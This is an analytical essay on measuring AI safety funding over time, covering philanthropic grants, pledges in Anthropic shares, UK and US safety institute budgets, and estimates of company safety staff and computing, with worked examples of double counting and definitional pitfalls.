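Coefficient's own figures are better for comparing 2024 with 2025, because the organisation knows what it approved and published both years together. But it hasn't published the list of grants behind those figures, so outsiders can't check whether it used the same definition for both years.

Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million with $168 million raises his 2024 total from $111.2 million to $215.6 million. Replacing the bulletin's $409 million with $351 million lowers the 2025 sum from $566 million to $508 million. These changes reduce the apparent fivefold rise to roughly two and a half times (2.4 with both changes, 2.6 with only the 2024 change).

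Even that is probably too high, because McAleese's total leaves out Longview. With a little under $30 million added for Longview's 2024 giving, the total slightly more than doubled, as did Coefficient's own commitments. This similarity is expected, because Coefficient supplied 78% of the money in 2024 and 69% in 2025 on these figures. A total for the field therefore mostly reflects one organisation's decisions.

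Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million, while the rest of its portfolio grew about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million. Someone who counted only technical research would therefore report much faster growth than someone who counted the whole portfolio.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In March it had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because its staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later. But in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It moved this fast partly by shortening its investigations. For example, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

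Grants this large are committed well before the work they fund is done. The grants to Redwood and Epoch add about $138 million to commitments in 2026. Spread evenly over their terms, they add about $58 million a year to spending while both are active.

### Concentration in a few large grants

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. The grant is nearly as large as everything the funder committed in 2024. If Coefficient had approved it on the other side of New Year, a different year's total would have included the $160 million, which is more than McAleese found in the whole field for 2024.

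Comparing the median grant with the mean quickly shows this kind of concentration. The median is the middle grant when grants are sorted by size. The mean is the total divided by the number of grants, so a few very large grants can pull it far above the median. In McAleese's analysis, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants had a median of about $257,000 and a mean of $1.67 million.

That median and mean limit how much the smaller grants can add up to. No grant in the lower half of the list is bigger than the median, so the lower half totals at most half the number of grants times $257,000. The whole list totals the number of grants times the mean, $1.67 million. The smaller half therefore holds at most 7.7% of the money, which leaves at least 92% in the larger half. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with a median of $100,000 and a mean of $274,000, the smaller half could hold up to 18%.

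Open Philanthropy sometimes published several similar grants as one entry, which makes the typical grant look bigger than it was. But funding is too concentrated in large grants for any regrouping to hide it, and 2026 will make it more concentrated. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, date from this year. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total about $298 million, or 30% of the $1 billion it expects to commit.

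A yearly total is therefore easier to interpret alongside the number of grants and their median size. If the total halved while the number and median held steady, a few very large grants probably hadn't recurred. If the number of grants halved, far more organisations would have lost support.

### Half a year, doubled

Large, irregular grants also make it risky to estimate a full year's spending from part of the year. The bulletin's July estimate of $350 million for Longview came from doubling a six-month increase of $177 million in the running total on Longview's website.

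Doubling Longview's January to June total of $177 million assumes that it will direct as much from July to December. But that total was already almost three times what Longview had directed in all of 2025. It may have included one or two huge grants, or older ones that Longview had only just added to its website, and in either case the second half would not match the first.

The later figure of $200 million, which is Longview's own target, would leave only $23 million for the second half. A drop of almost 90% in Longview's giving seems unlikely. The target and the website's figure probably cover different things. If so, subtracting one from the other is no better than doubling the first-half figure.

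The method would be even less accurate for other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations between September and November, so doubling its first-half total would have given a figure close to zero. Multiplying Coefficient's August total by 12 gives $4.2 billion. It is safer to add up the latest 12 months, or to compare a half-year with the same half of the previous year.

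### Pledges in AI company shares

The biggest sums in discussions of future AI safety funding come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the listing price of $83 a share, the Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The pledge's estimated value had risen by more than $30 billion without anyone giving anything away.

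Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not settled the amounts, the dates or the recipients. They also agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

The company's Public Benefit Fund is further along, because Anthropic has transferred 846.8 million shares to it, or 5% of the company. They were worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the shares have not left the company, and it has announced no timetable for paying anything out. The fund's value is also unstable, since each $1 change in the share price changes it by $847 million, which is more than the bulletin's sum for all AI safety funders in 2025.

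The fund's stated purpose isn't AI safety either. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will keep its AI safety and interpretability research inside the company and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible. Anthropic has mentioned using it to deal with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic employees have also pledged perhaps $23 billion, before the company's matching contributions, and some of that may well reach safety organisations. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and those who use donor-advised funds (charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out) could take much longer to pass the money on.

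Money from AI shares can also go to causes other than AI safety. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that Coefficient will put such gains towards mosquito nets. Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that projection covers every cause and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

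The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund both count as zero in the spreading formula because neither has yet produced a grant to an AI safety organisation. When one does, a compiler should enter the grant at its dollar value on the day of approval and ignore later changes in the share price unless the recipient still holds the shares. The closest thing to AI safety money in Anthropic's recent giving is the $40 million it gave this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes this as policy spending rather than charity. A compiler could reasonably count it, since the money has already been given, but it isn't part of either pledge.

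The prospect of all this money may already be affecting grants. Coefficient Giving cites a possible wave of new donors as one reason for making bigger grants now, so that organisations will be large enough to use the money if it comes. Existing donors' wealth may also depend on the same companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who between them fund Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would both shrink the pledges and put current grants at risk.

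## Government budgets

Public funding for AI safety is hard to add up, though it doesn't rise and fall with AI share prices as donors' wealth may. Some governments have institutes that test advanced AI, and the budgets of the British and American ones are fairly easy to find. Most other public safety work has no budget line of its own. Announcements often omit the years the funding covers, and a new package can include money that ministers have already announced.

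### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, often before their release, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million, 9% less, for each of the next four financial years, which run from April to March. According to a footnote, the money would maintain current operations. With inflation at 3%, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what £55 million buys in 2026/27.

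The outlook changed in October 2026. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced an "additional £120 million investment" in AISI, but attached no years to the sum. Here are two ways of adding it to the existing plan, in millions of pounds:

| Financial year | Existing plan | Extra money spread over three years | Extra money all in 2027/28 |
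|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

If the money is spread out over time, AISI's budget grows by two-thirds and stays at that level. If it all arrives at once, the budget triples and then drops back, which would look like panic followed by neglect. A series that stopped in September 2026 would have shown a slow decline.

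The same Budget contained other items that might count as AI safety funding. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI systems operating outside their intended controls. That seems to fit a narrow definition of AI safety, and brings the total to £160 million. Adding £165 million for biosecurity and £154 million for three cybersecurity items would raise it to £479 million, but much of that pays for using AI against diseases and hackers rather than for making AI safe.

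Older announcements overlap. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's £240 million for the four years is part of a £2 billion plan for AI, so adding the two would count the £240 million twice.

The figures that Parliament votes on can be misleading about whether AI safety spending is rising or falling. In its memorandum on the 2026/27 budget, DSIT (2026) puts AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", along with broadband and the media regulator. Capital spending under that heading, which includes research, was set to rise by 89%, mostly because of computing capacity and investments in AI start-ups, while AISI's own allocation was falling.

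All these figures are budgets, not expenditure. DSIT warns that its spending may differ from its plans because it can move money between years and programmes.

DSIT's annual report, published in July, gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) "over a 100 technical staff" (DSIT 2026). AISI's website gives a similar figure and also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees in all, which probably leaves those teams out. The full headcount cannot be worked out from the budget either. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000. The £66 million budget would pay more than 450 people at that rate, so much of the money must go on other things, such as computing and grants.

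### One announcement, several yearly figures

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the UK government announced £100 million in April 2023. It wasn't clear how many years the money was meant to cover. The reader who projected $189 million of AI safety spending for 2024 estimated the taskforce's spending that year at $20 million, which implies the £100 million would last between six and seven years.

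Other periods are at least as plausible, and the choice decides whether British funding later rose or fell:

| Assumed period | Taskforce, £ million a year | Change from that to AISI's £66 million in 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 100 | Down 34% |
| Two years | 50 | Up 32% |
| Five years | 20 | Up 230% |

Spreading the taskforce's funding over two years is perhaps the most natural assumption, because that fills the gap between the announcement and AISI's £66 million allocation. Spreading it over five years can also count funding for the taskforce after it no longer existed. If a compiler enters £20 million a year for the taskforce through 2027/28 and adds AISI's budget on a separate row, the total for 2025/26 is £86 million.

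The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI was backed by £360 million of government money, without saying which years this covered. If it runs to March 2030, subtracting the £66 million and the £240 million leaves £54 million (£27 million a year) for the first two financial years. That £54 million is only about half of what the government announced for the taskforce. If the £360 million covers only the institute's first three years, it averages £120 million a year, around twice AISI's published budgets. Neither reading fits well, so it would be unwise to derive a yearly figure from the £360 million.

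### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the instructions from Congress for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million was for expanding its AI work through CAISI. CAISI might not have received the full $10 million. AISI's £60 million, or about $80 million, is about eight times that maximum.

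The larger figure, $55 million, is sometimes counted as safety funding. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, puts it in the title. Only a broad definition of safety could justify that. CAISI's $10 million is part of the $55 million, so adding the two would count it twice. The post also claims that CAISI's $10 million matches the amounts for 2024 and 2025. If so, the budget has not grown in three years, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for that.

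American budgets also go through several stages, and one stage can show a cut where another shows an increase. For 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, about $628 million (43%) less than the year before. Congress voted $1.85 billion, a rise of 27%. The White House proposed cuts again for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A compiler who uses the request for the newest year because Congress hasn't voted yet could report a steep cut each spring and have to retract it the following winter.

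Money that Congress has approved is not necessarily spent yet. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a timeline in which the executive branch is reviewing NIST's plan for spending the 2026 money. The size of CAISI's staff is even harder to determine, because there seems to be no official headcount.

### Other institutes, and the missing figures

The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has an AI safety unit, but the unit doesn't seem to have a published budget or headcount of its own.

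The New York Times lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, but gives no budgets. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, an average of C$10 million a year.

There appears to be no public figure for China's funding or staff. The Chinese and French institutes are both networks of existing institutions. Their members presumably pay for much of the work from their own budgets, so a figure for the network alone would leave that spending out.

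These gaps should stay blank in a table. Entering zero would make the first published budget look like new spending, even if the institute had already had the money for years. A total with blanks doesn't cover the whole world, so a compiler should label it with the countries it includes.

### New names and changed remits

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Because the narrow definition depends on stated aims, either change could remove an institute from the count.

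The budget of the British AI Security Institute (AISI) would probably still count under a narrow definition of AI safety. The government's statement on the institute, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), stresses national security and crime. But in a letter about the institute, Kyle, then the technology secretary, also warned of risks from "the models themselves", not just from people who misuse them. AISI still lists research on alignment and on controlling systems that are "somewhat misaligned". It also studies how AI could influence people's views, which fits a narrow definition less well.

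CAISI is harder to classify. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for it: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them mentions catastrophic risk. A compiler who counts spending by stated aims would probably exclude CAISI from 2025 onwards, while one who counts by activities might still include its testing work.

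Dropping CAISI would lower the series by at most $10 million. Dropping AISI as well would remove another £66 million (about $88 million) in 2025/26, equal to almost 80% of the $111.2 million count of 2024 spending, which covered donors and one American government programme. Reclassifying both institutes could therefore make spending appear to fall sharply even if neither lost any money. The best protection is to publish figures for the year of the change under both rules, so that readers can see how much of the fall comes from the new rule.

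The UK budget series may soon have another break. Computer Weekly reports that the new government decided to disband DSIT, and that a member of the House of Lords expected such a reorganisation to take 12 months. By September 2026, the minister for AI worked in both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee. If AISI's budget moves to another department's accounts, it will no longer appear in the table that made it easy to follow. The new department might also charge AISI for offices or administration that DSIT used to cover, which would change the budget figure even if the institute's work stayed the same.

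### Safety inside research programmes

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. ARIA launched it in 2024 with £59 million, to be spent over several years. DSIT's plans show ARIA's total budget rising from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, but they don't give a separate figure for Safeguarded AI. Because ARIA funds many kinds of science, growth in its total budget doesn't show how its safety spending will change.

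AISI also gives grants. It says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million, some of it for alignment research. Outside funders contribute to the alignment grants, including Schmidt Sciences, which is listed separately in Manifund's funder bulletin. AISI's share presumably comes out of its own £66 million, so adding the £15 million to that figure and to the bulletin's total could count some money twice. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller scheme, which has £5 million for projects of up to £200,000 each, enough for at least 25 projects.

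UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds most public research in the UK, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a government text republished by UKPOL. This is the largest British sum, at £400 million a year, but the least informative, because the text doesn't specify a share for safety. A 1% share would be £4 million a year, while a 15% share would be £60 million, as much as AISI's planned budget. Without a list of projects, any figure for UKRI in a total of safety funding would be mostly a guess.

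The US National Science Foundation (NSF) split its $20 million safety programme evenly between 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the money. Adding that $5 million to the NSF's $20 million would count it twice and overstate the funding available to researchers as $25 million.

The compiler can correct the total by subtracting $5 million once, from either funder. For a separate estimate of government funding, the $5 million should come out of the NSF's row, leaving $15 million, or $7.5 million a year if the donation was split evenly across the years.

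The double count can also create a false trend. If Open Philanthropy's database records the whole $5 million in 2023, adding the two sources gives $15 million for 2023 and $10 million for 2024, even though the programme's funding was level. An error of $5 million is small in a field-wide total, but double counting would matter more if governments and donors started to share the cost of larger programmes.

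### What US contract data can reveal

The US government also publishes its contracts. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched for new contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Their latest batch, from September 2023 to March 2026, has 1,743 contracts. The government had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion to them. Their potential value, which includes work that agencies may never order, was $91.8 billion.

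Neither figure shows how much was spent on safety. Denford and colleagues sort the contracts by standard American industry codes, which describe a type of business. Two codes, one for professional and technical services and one for information, cover 98% of the spending. A firm that tests whether a model can help build a weapon could have the same code as a firm that uses AI to schedule aircraft repairs. Sorting by agency doesn't help much either, since the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the contracts' potential value.

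The analysis compares three batches of contracts that cover about 64, 20 and 30 months, so its percentage increases aren't yearly growth rates. Some totals may also be cumulative, since the analysis gives the Defense Department 657 contracts for 2024, but the 2024 batch contains only 489 for all agencies.

Someone could search contract descriptions for phrases such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and read the matching contracts one by one, which might give a useful minimum for what agencies buy from outside firms. This would miss contracts with vague descriptions. It would also miss the American programmes most clearly about safety, because the NSF paid for its research through grants and CAISI's own employees are on the government payroll.

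## Spending and staff inside AI companies

AI companies may now spend more on safety than donors and governments do, but none of the largest seems to publish a safety budget. Financial disclosures to investors don't necessarily include one either. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists ten takeaways from the company's October 2026 prospectus, which cover revenue, cash and computing commitments but give no figure for safety. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, released detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. Epoch AI sorts their costs into research computing, computing for customers, staff and other items, and any of the four could include safety work.

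The narrow definition of AI safety, which goes by stated aims, also works poorly for companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A generous reading of that could bring all of Anthropic into the count, including its sales staff. Compilers therefore count safety teams instead, and have to guess which teams qualify and what they cost.

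### McAleese's cost model

McAleese's total for 2024 leaves out company teams, whose cost he estimated separately. He asked how much donors would have to pay to run the same teams as non-profits:

Yearly cost = safety staff × average pay × 2

The estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture (a start-up founded in 2022) was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The reader's projection for 2024 includes $30 million for companies, which looks like the same estimate rounded.

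The 2 accounts for an employer's costs besides salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits typically add about 30% to an employee's pay, and offices, travel, events and computing add more. To estimate the total, McAleese looked at the tax returns of two safety non-profits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. He settled on 2 as a rule of thumb.

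That choice has a large effect. An estimate of $32 million implies $16 million of pay, and applying the two non-profits' ratios to the same payroll gives $26 million and $53 million. McAleese thought his figure was probably too low, because he expected companies such as OpenAI to spend much more on computing than Redwood does. The method doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that computing costs per researcher are the same at a company as at a small non-profit.

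### How many people work on safety

Outsiders have put more effort into counting staff than into estimating the model's other inputs. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but called the underlying count a rough estimate (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety role.

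McAleese's 2025 list of safety researchers has only 85 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than a quarter as many. Including xAI explains almost none of the gap, since Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people. Growth explains some of it, but even if the other three companies had doubled their technical safety staff between the two counts, a gap of about 200 people would remain.

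Different definitions of safety staff could easily account for those 200. A hypothetical company might have 40 researchers working on alignment and interpretability, 60 engineers building filters against harmful requests, 30 people reviewing abuse reports and 20 working on policy. Its safety staff would number 40 if only the researchers were counted, or 150 if every job with a safety purpose were included. Mentat mentions a safety staff of roughly 200 at OpenAI alone, more than twice McAleese's total for three companies, so a broader definition seems likely. If Olson's count includes OpenAI's 200, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

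The companies could remove most of the ambiguity in Olson's count if they all fully answered a question the Future of Life Institute has already asked them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine AI companies in July, the institute asked each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time equivalents in each. It told them to count every person once, under their main team, and to separate immediate product safety from more fundamental research.

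Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a chatbot's restrictions, so it probably falls outside the narrow definition. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people worked on any of them. Anthropic named four areas "and more", and Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. xAI did not return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

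The index comes out twice a year with largely stable indicators, so if companies answered with actual headcounts, it would provide a series with two points a year. At present, a company could halve one of its listed teams and give the same reply in the next edition.

The percentage of staff who work on safety can also mislead, because it falls when the rest of the company grows faster. Mentat reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so while keeping 200 safety staff, that percentage would fall by almost half.

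Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of how much work gets done, because AI now does some of it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. A safety team of 20 people directing hundreds of agents has a very different budget from a team of 20 who write their own code, but both count as 20 in the model.

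### The model with 2026 figures

Nobody has published average pay for safety staff in 2026, so any update has to assume a figure. Anthropic's 2025 spending is a rough guide. Epoch AI puts its total costs that year at $9.7 billion, including about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else except computing. Assuming an average of 2,500 employees that year, the $2.9 billion comes to about $1.2 million per employee. Under McAleese's rule that total cost is twice pay, average pay would be about $600,000. This could be too high, since that sum also covers expenses such as lawyers and marketing, or too low for researchers whom several companies want to hire.

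Outsiders could only guess how much AI companies spent on computing for safety work until September 2026, when Anthropic published an estimate of how it divides its computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development computing between 13 and 20 July. Converting that share to dollars requires Anthropic's total computing spending and the fraction of it that goes to research and development. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the total at nearly $10 billion for July to September, or close to $40 billion a year.

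The second is the share of that money that goes to research and development rather than serving customers. In 2025 it was about 60% ($4.1 billion out of $6.8 billion), but it has probably fallen. Serving customers cost Anthropic 60% of its revenue in 2025. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the 2025 rate, serving customers would have cost about $10 billion that quarter, leaving no computing for research. That cost must therefore have fallen relative to revenue, but by an unknown amount, so the table below uses research shares of 30% and 60%. The safety share of 6% then comes to $720 million or $1.44 billion a year.

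| Version of the model | Safety staff | Average pay | Multiplier | Separate computing, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate, with an assumed split between staff and pay | 80 | $200,000 | 2 | – | 32 |
| Olson's staff count, same pay | 373 | $200,000 | 2 | – | 149 |
| Olson's staff count, higher pay | 373 | $600,000 | 2 | – | 448 |
| McAleese's 2025 staff list, higher pay | 85 | $600,000 | 2 | – | 102 |
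| Olson's count, plus Anthropic's safety computing (30% research share) | 373 | $600,000 | 1.3 | 720 | 1,011 |
| Olson's count, plus Anthropic's safety computing (60% research share) | 373 | $600,000 | 1.3 | 1,440 | 1,731 |

The first row splits McAleese's $16 million of pay into 80 people at $200,000 each for illustration. The last two rows use a multiplier of 1.3, which covers taxes and benefits, because the usual multiplier of 2 includes some computing and using it would count that computing twice. Those two rows leave out offices and travel. The rows also cover different companies, since McAleese's original four included Conjecture and Olson's included xAI.

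Assuming higher pay and more staff raises the estimate from $32 million to $448 million, and using the shorter staff list lowers it to $102 million. Computing makes up 83% of the total in the last row, even though that row includes computing for only one company. On the lower assumption, Anthropic's safety computing alone costs more than the funder bulletin's $566 million for all donors in 2025. If these figures are even roughly right, companies are the largest part of the field.

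These figures may be wrong. Anthropic calculated the 6% itself from a single week, and multiplying one week by 52 is riskier than doubling half a year of grants. One large experiment that week could have pushed the share up or down. The 6% is also a share of computing, which may not cost 6% of the money. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer than final training runs do, so equal spending can buy different amounts of calculation. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. If it includes making Claude refuse dangerous requests in a commercial product, much of the $720 million would not count under a strict version of the narrow test.

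Monitoring raises the same problem at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). For every $1 billion of monitored computing, that would be $200 million, six times McAleese's original estimate for four companies. Checking whether AI agents are misbehaving clearly serves safety, and it fits the narrow definition if the worry is loss of control. But it is also a running cost that grows with the company's use of its own models. A compiler who includes it should list it separately from research.

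Growth in computing spending can also hide a decline in the priority a company gives safety. Anthropic's computing spending grows about fourfold a year. If safety's share of it halved over a year, from 6% to 3%, the company's spending on safety computing would still double. Headcount might reflect neither the increase in spending nor the drop in share.

A single measurement can't show any of these changes, so the value of Anthropic's figure depends on whether the company repeats the measurement with the same definition. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one. With that monitoring, the figures would be the best series available on safety inside any AI company.

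### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety resources in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new superalignment team over the next four years. The team would work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. Jan Leike, who co-led it, resigned in 2024 after disagreements with the company's leadership. An essay called *AI Safety at a crossroads* argues that competition and growing investment made the promise impossible to keep, but gives no figures for how much computing power the team received.

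Outsiders couldn't have produced those figures. To check the promise, they would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured in July 2023, how much the team used each year, and whether safety work by other teams counted. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any of this. Even the size of its whole research budget is an outside estimate by Denain and Wu, who put it at around $5 billion of computing in 2024 and note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing.

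The wording also made the promise much smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of OpenAI's stock of computing on one date, though people often shorten it to "20% of OpenAI's computing". Suppose that stock was 100 units, so the team could use 20 units in each of the four years. Suppose also that OpenAI's computing tripled every year, which is about how fast its computing spending now grows, according to Josh You. OpenAI could then have kept its promise while the team's share fell from 20% in the first year to 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth.

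The promise has no usable dollar value for a time series. Counting 20% of each year's computing would show an enormous boom in spending. Counting a fixed amount per year would require knowing the size and price of the 2023 computing stock, and neither figure would show whether the team received any of it. The promise is best left out, like the Anthropic founders' pledges, until there is a record of delivery.

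Some researchers want to turn promises like this into rules. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing for transparent safety research. Gan models how a company could take the extra computing from either customers or research that makes AI more capable. In the model, fixing a safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable, as a good deal of it does.

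A rule would need much better records than exist now. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job it runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as the user, the model and the type of work. Companies would then publish totals by purpose. Dean and Larsen think this basic version would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown in AI development depended on it, but they argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Anthropic's safety share was 6% of research computing only. If the error is 6% of all a company's computing, it would be larger than that entire share, and auditing good enough to verify a slowdown might still miss a halving of safety work.

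The auditors would also need to agree on what counts as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. Their proposed definition tends to count doubtful work as capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, because companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as something else. That makes sense for limiting AI progress, but a safety total calculated the same way would be low. It would also be hard to compare with Anthropic's own figure of 6%, which may use a broader definition of safety work.

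### Publications and job adverts

Outsiders without access to internal records can look at what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Lennart Finke, January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model read each title and gave the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a trend line for each company.

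The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. That conclusion seems too strong, because Anthropic's 86 posts average only about 17 a year, and reclassifying one post changes a year's share by around six percentage points. OpenAI averaged even fewer, at about six posts a year. In a version posted for discussion, Finke added that the three companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

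Rounding adds another error. A paper with a 45% chance of being about safety counts as zero, and one with a 55% chance counts as a full safety paper. Ten papers at 45% would add nothing to the total, although the model's probabilities imply that four or five of them were about safety. Judging by title alone makes borderline cases more likely.

Readers found a more serious gap in Finke's data, which covered Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts. This omission lowers Anthropic's measured safety share, and it could produce a downward trend by itself if the company moved more of its safety writing to the blog over time. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

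Another reader objected that public data cannot answer the question at all, because leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that they mostly don't. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the safety share of its publications but doesn't show how it divides its effort on Gemini.

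The safety share of a company's publications can change even when the safety share of its work does not. Suppose a company does 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects every year. In the first year it publishes 50 of each. In the second it publishes 50 safety projects and 150 capability projects to promote its products. The published safety share falls from 50% to 25%, while the true share stays at 10%. Finke raised this possibility for Anthropic, whose product teams may have become more vocal. Conversely, a company that stops publishing capability research will look more devoted to safety.

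The objection is convincing for levels, because publication shares are a very poor guide to what fraction of a company's resources goes to safety. They might still reveal a sharp decline, if the number of safety papers dropped and their authors began listing other employers. Even then, the decline would show up late, because papers describe work done months earlier.

Job adverts should show changes sooner. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November 2026. Companies usually take adverts down after filling a job, so without the archive, anyone who started counting in 2027 could not recover the 2026 postings and would have to estimate them. Later compilers can also apply a new definition of safety to the old adverts, which avoids a break in the series.

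Epoch AI doesn't appear to publish the share of the job postings that are for safety roles, but someone could calculate it by sorting the postings into narrow safety research, product safety and everything else. A freeze on safety hiring would then show up within weeks, long before it affected a yearly headcount.

Adverts show who a company wants to hire, though, and are only loosely linked to staff numbers. One advert can lead to ten hires or none. If ten safety researchers resign and the company advertises for replacements, postings rise while the team shrinks. A company that recruits through personal contacts may never advertise its most senior jobs. The archive also covers only two companies and misses transfers between teams, which is probably how a company would move people out of safety if it wanted to do so quietly.

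## Counting the people who work on AI safety

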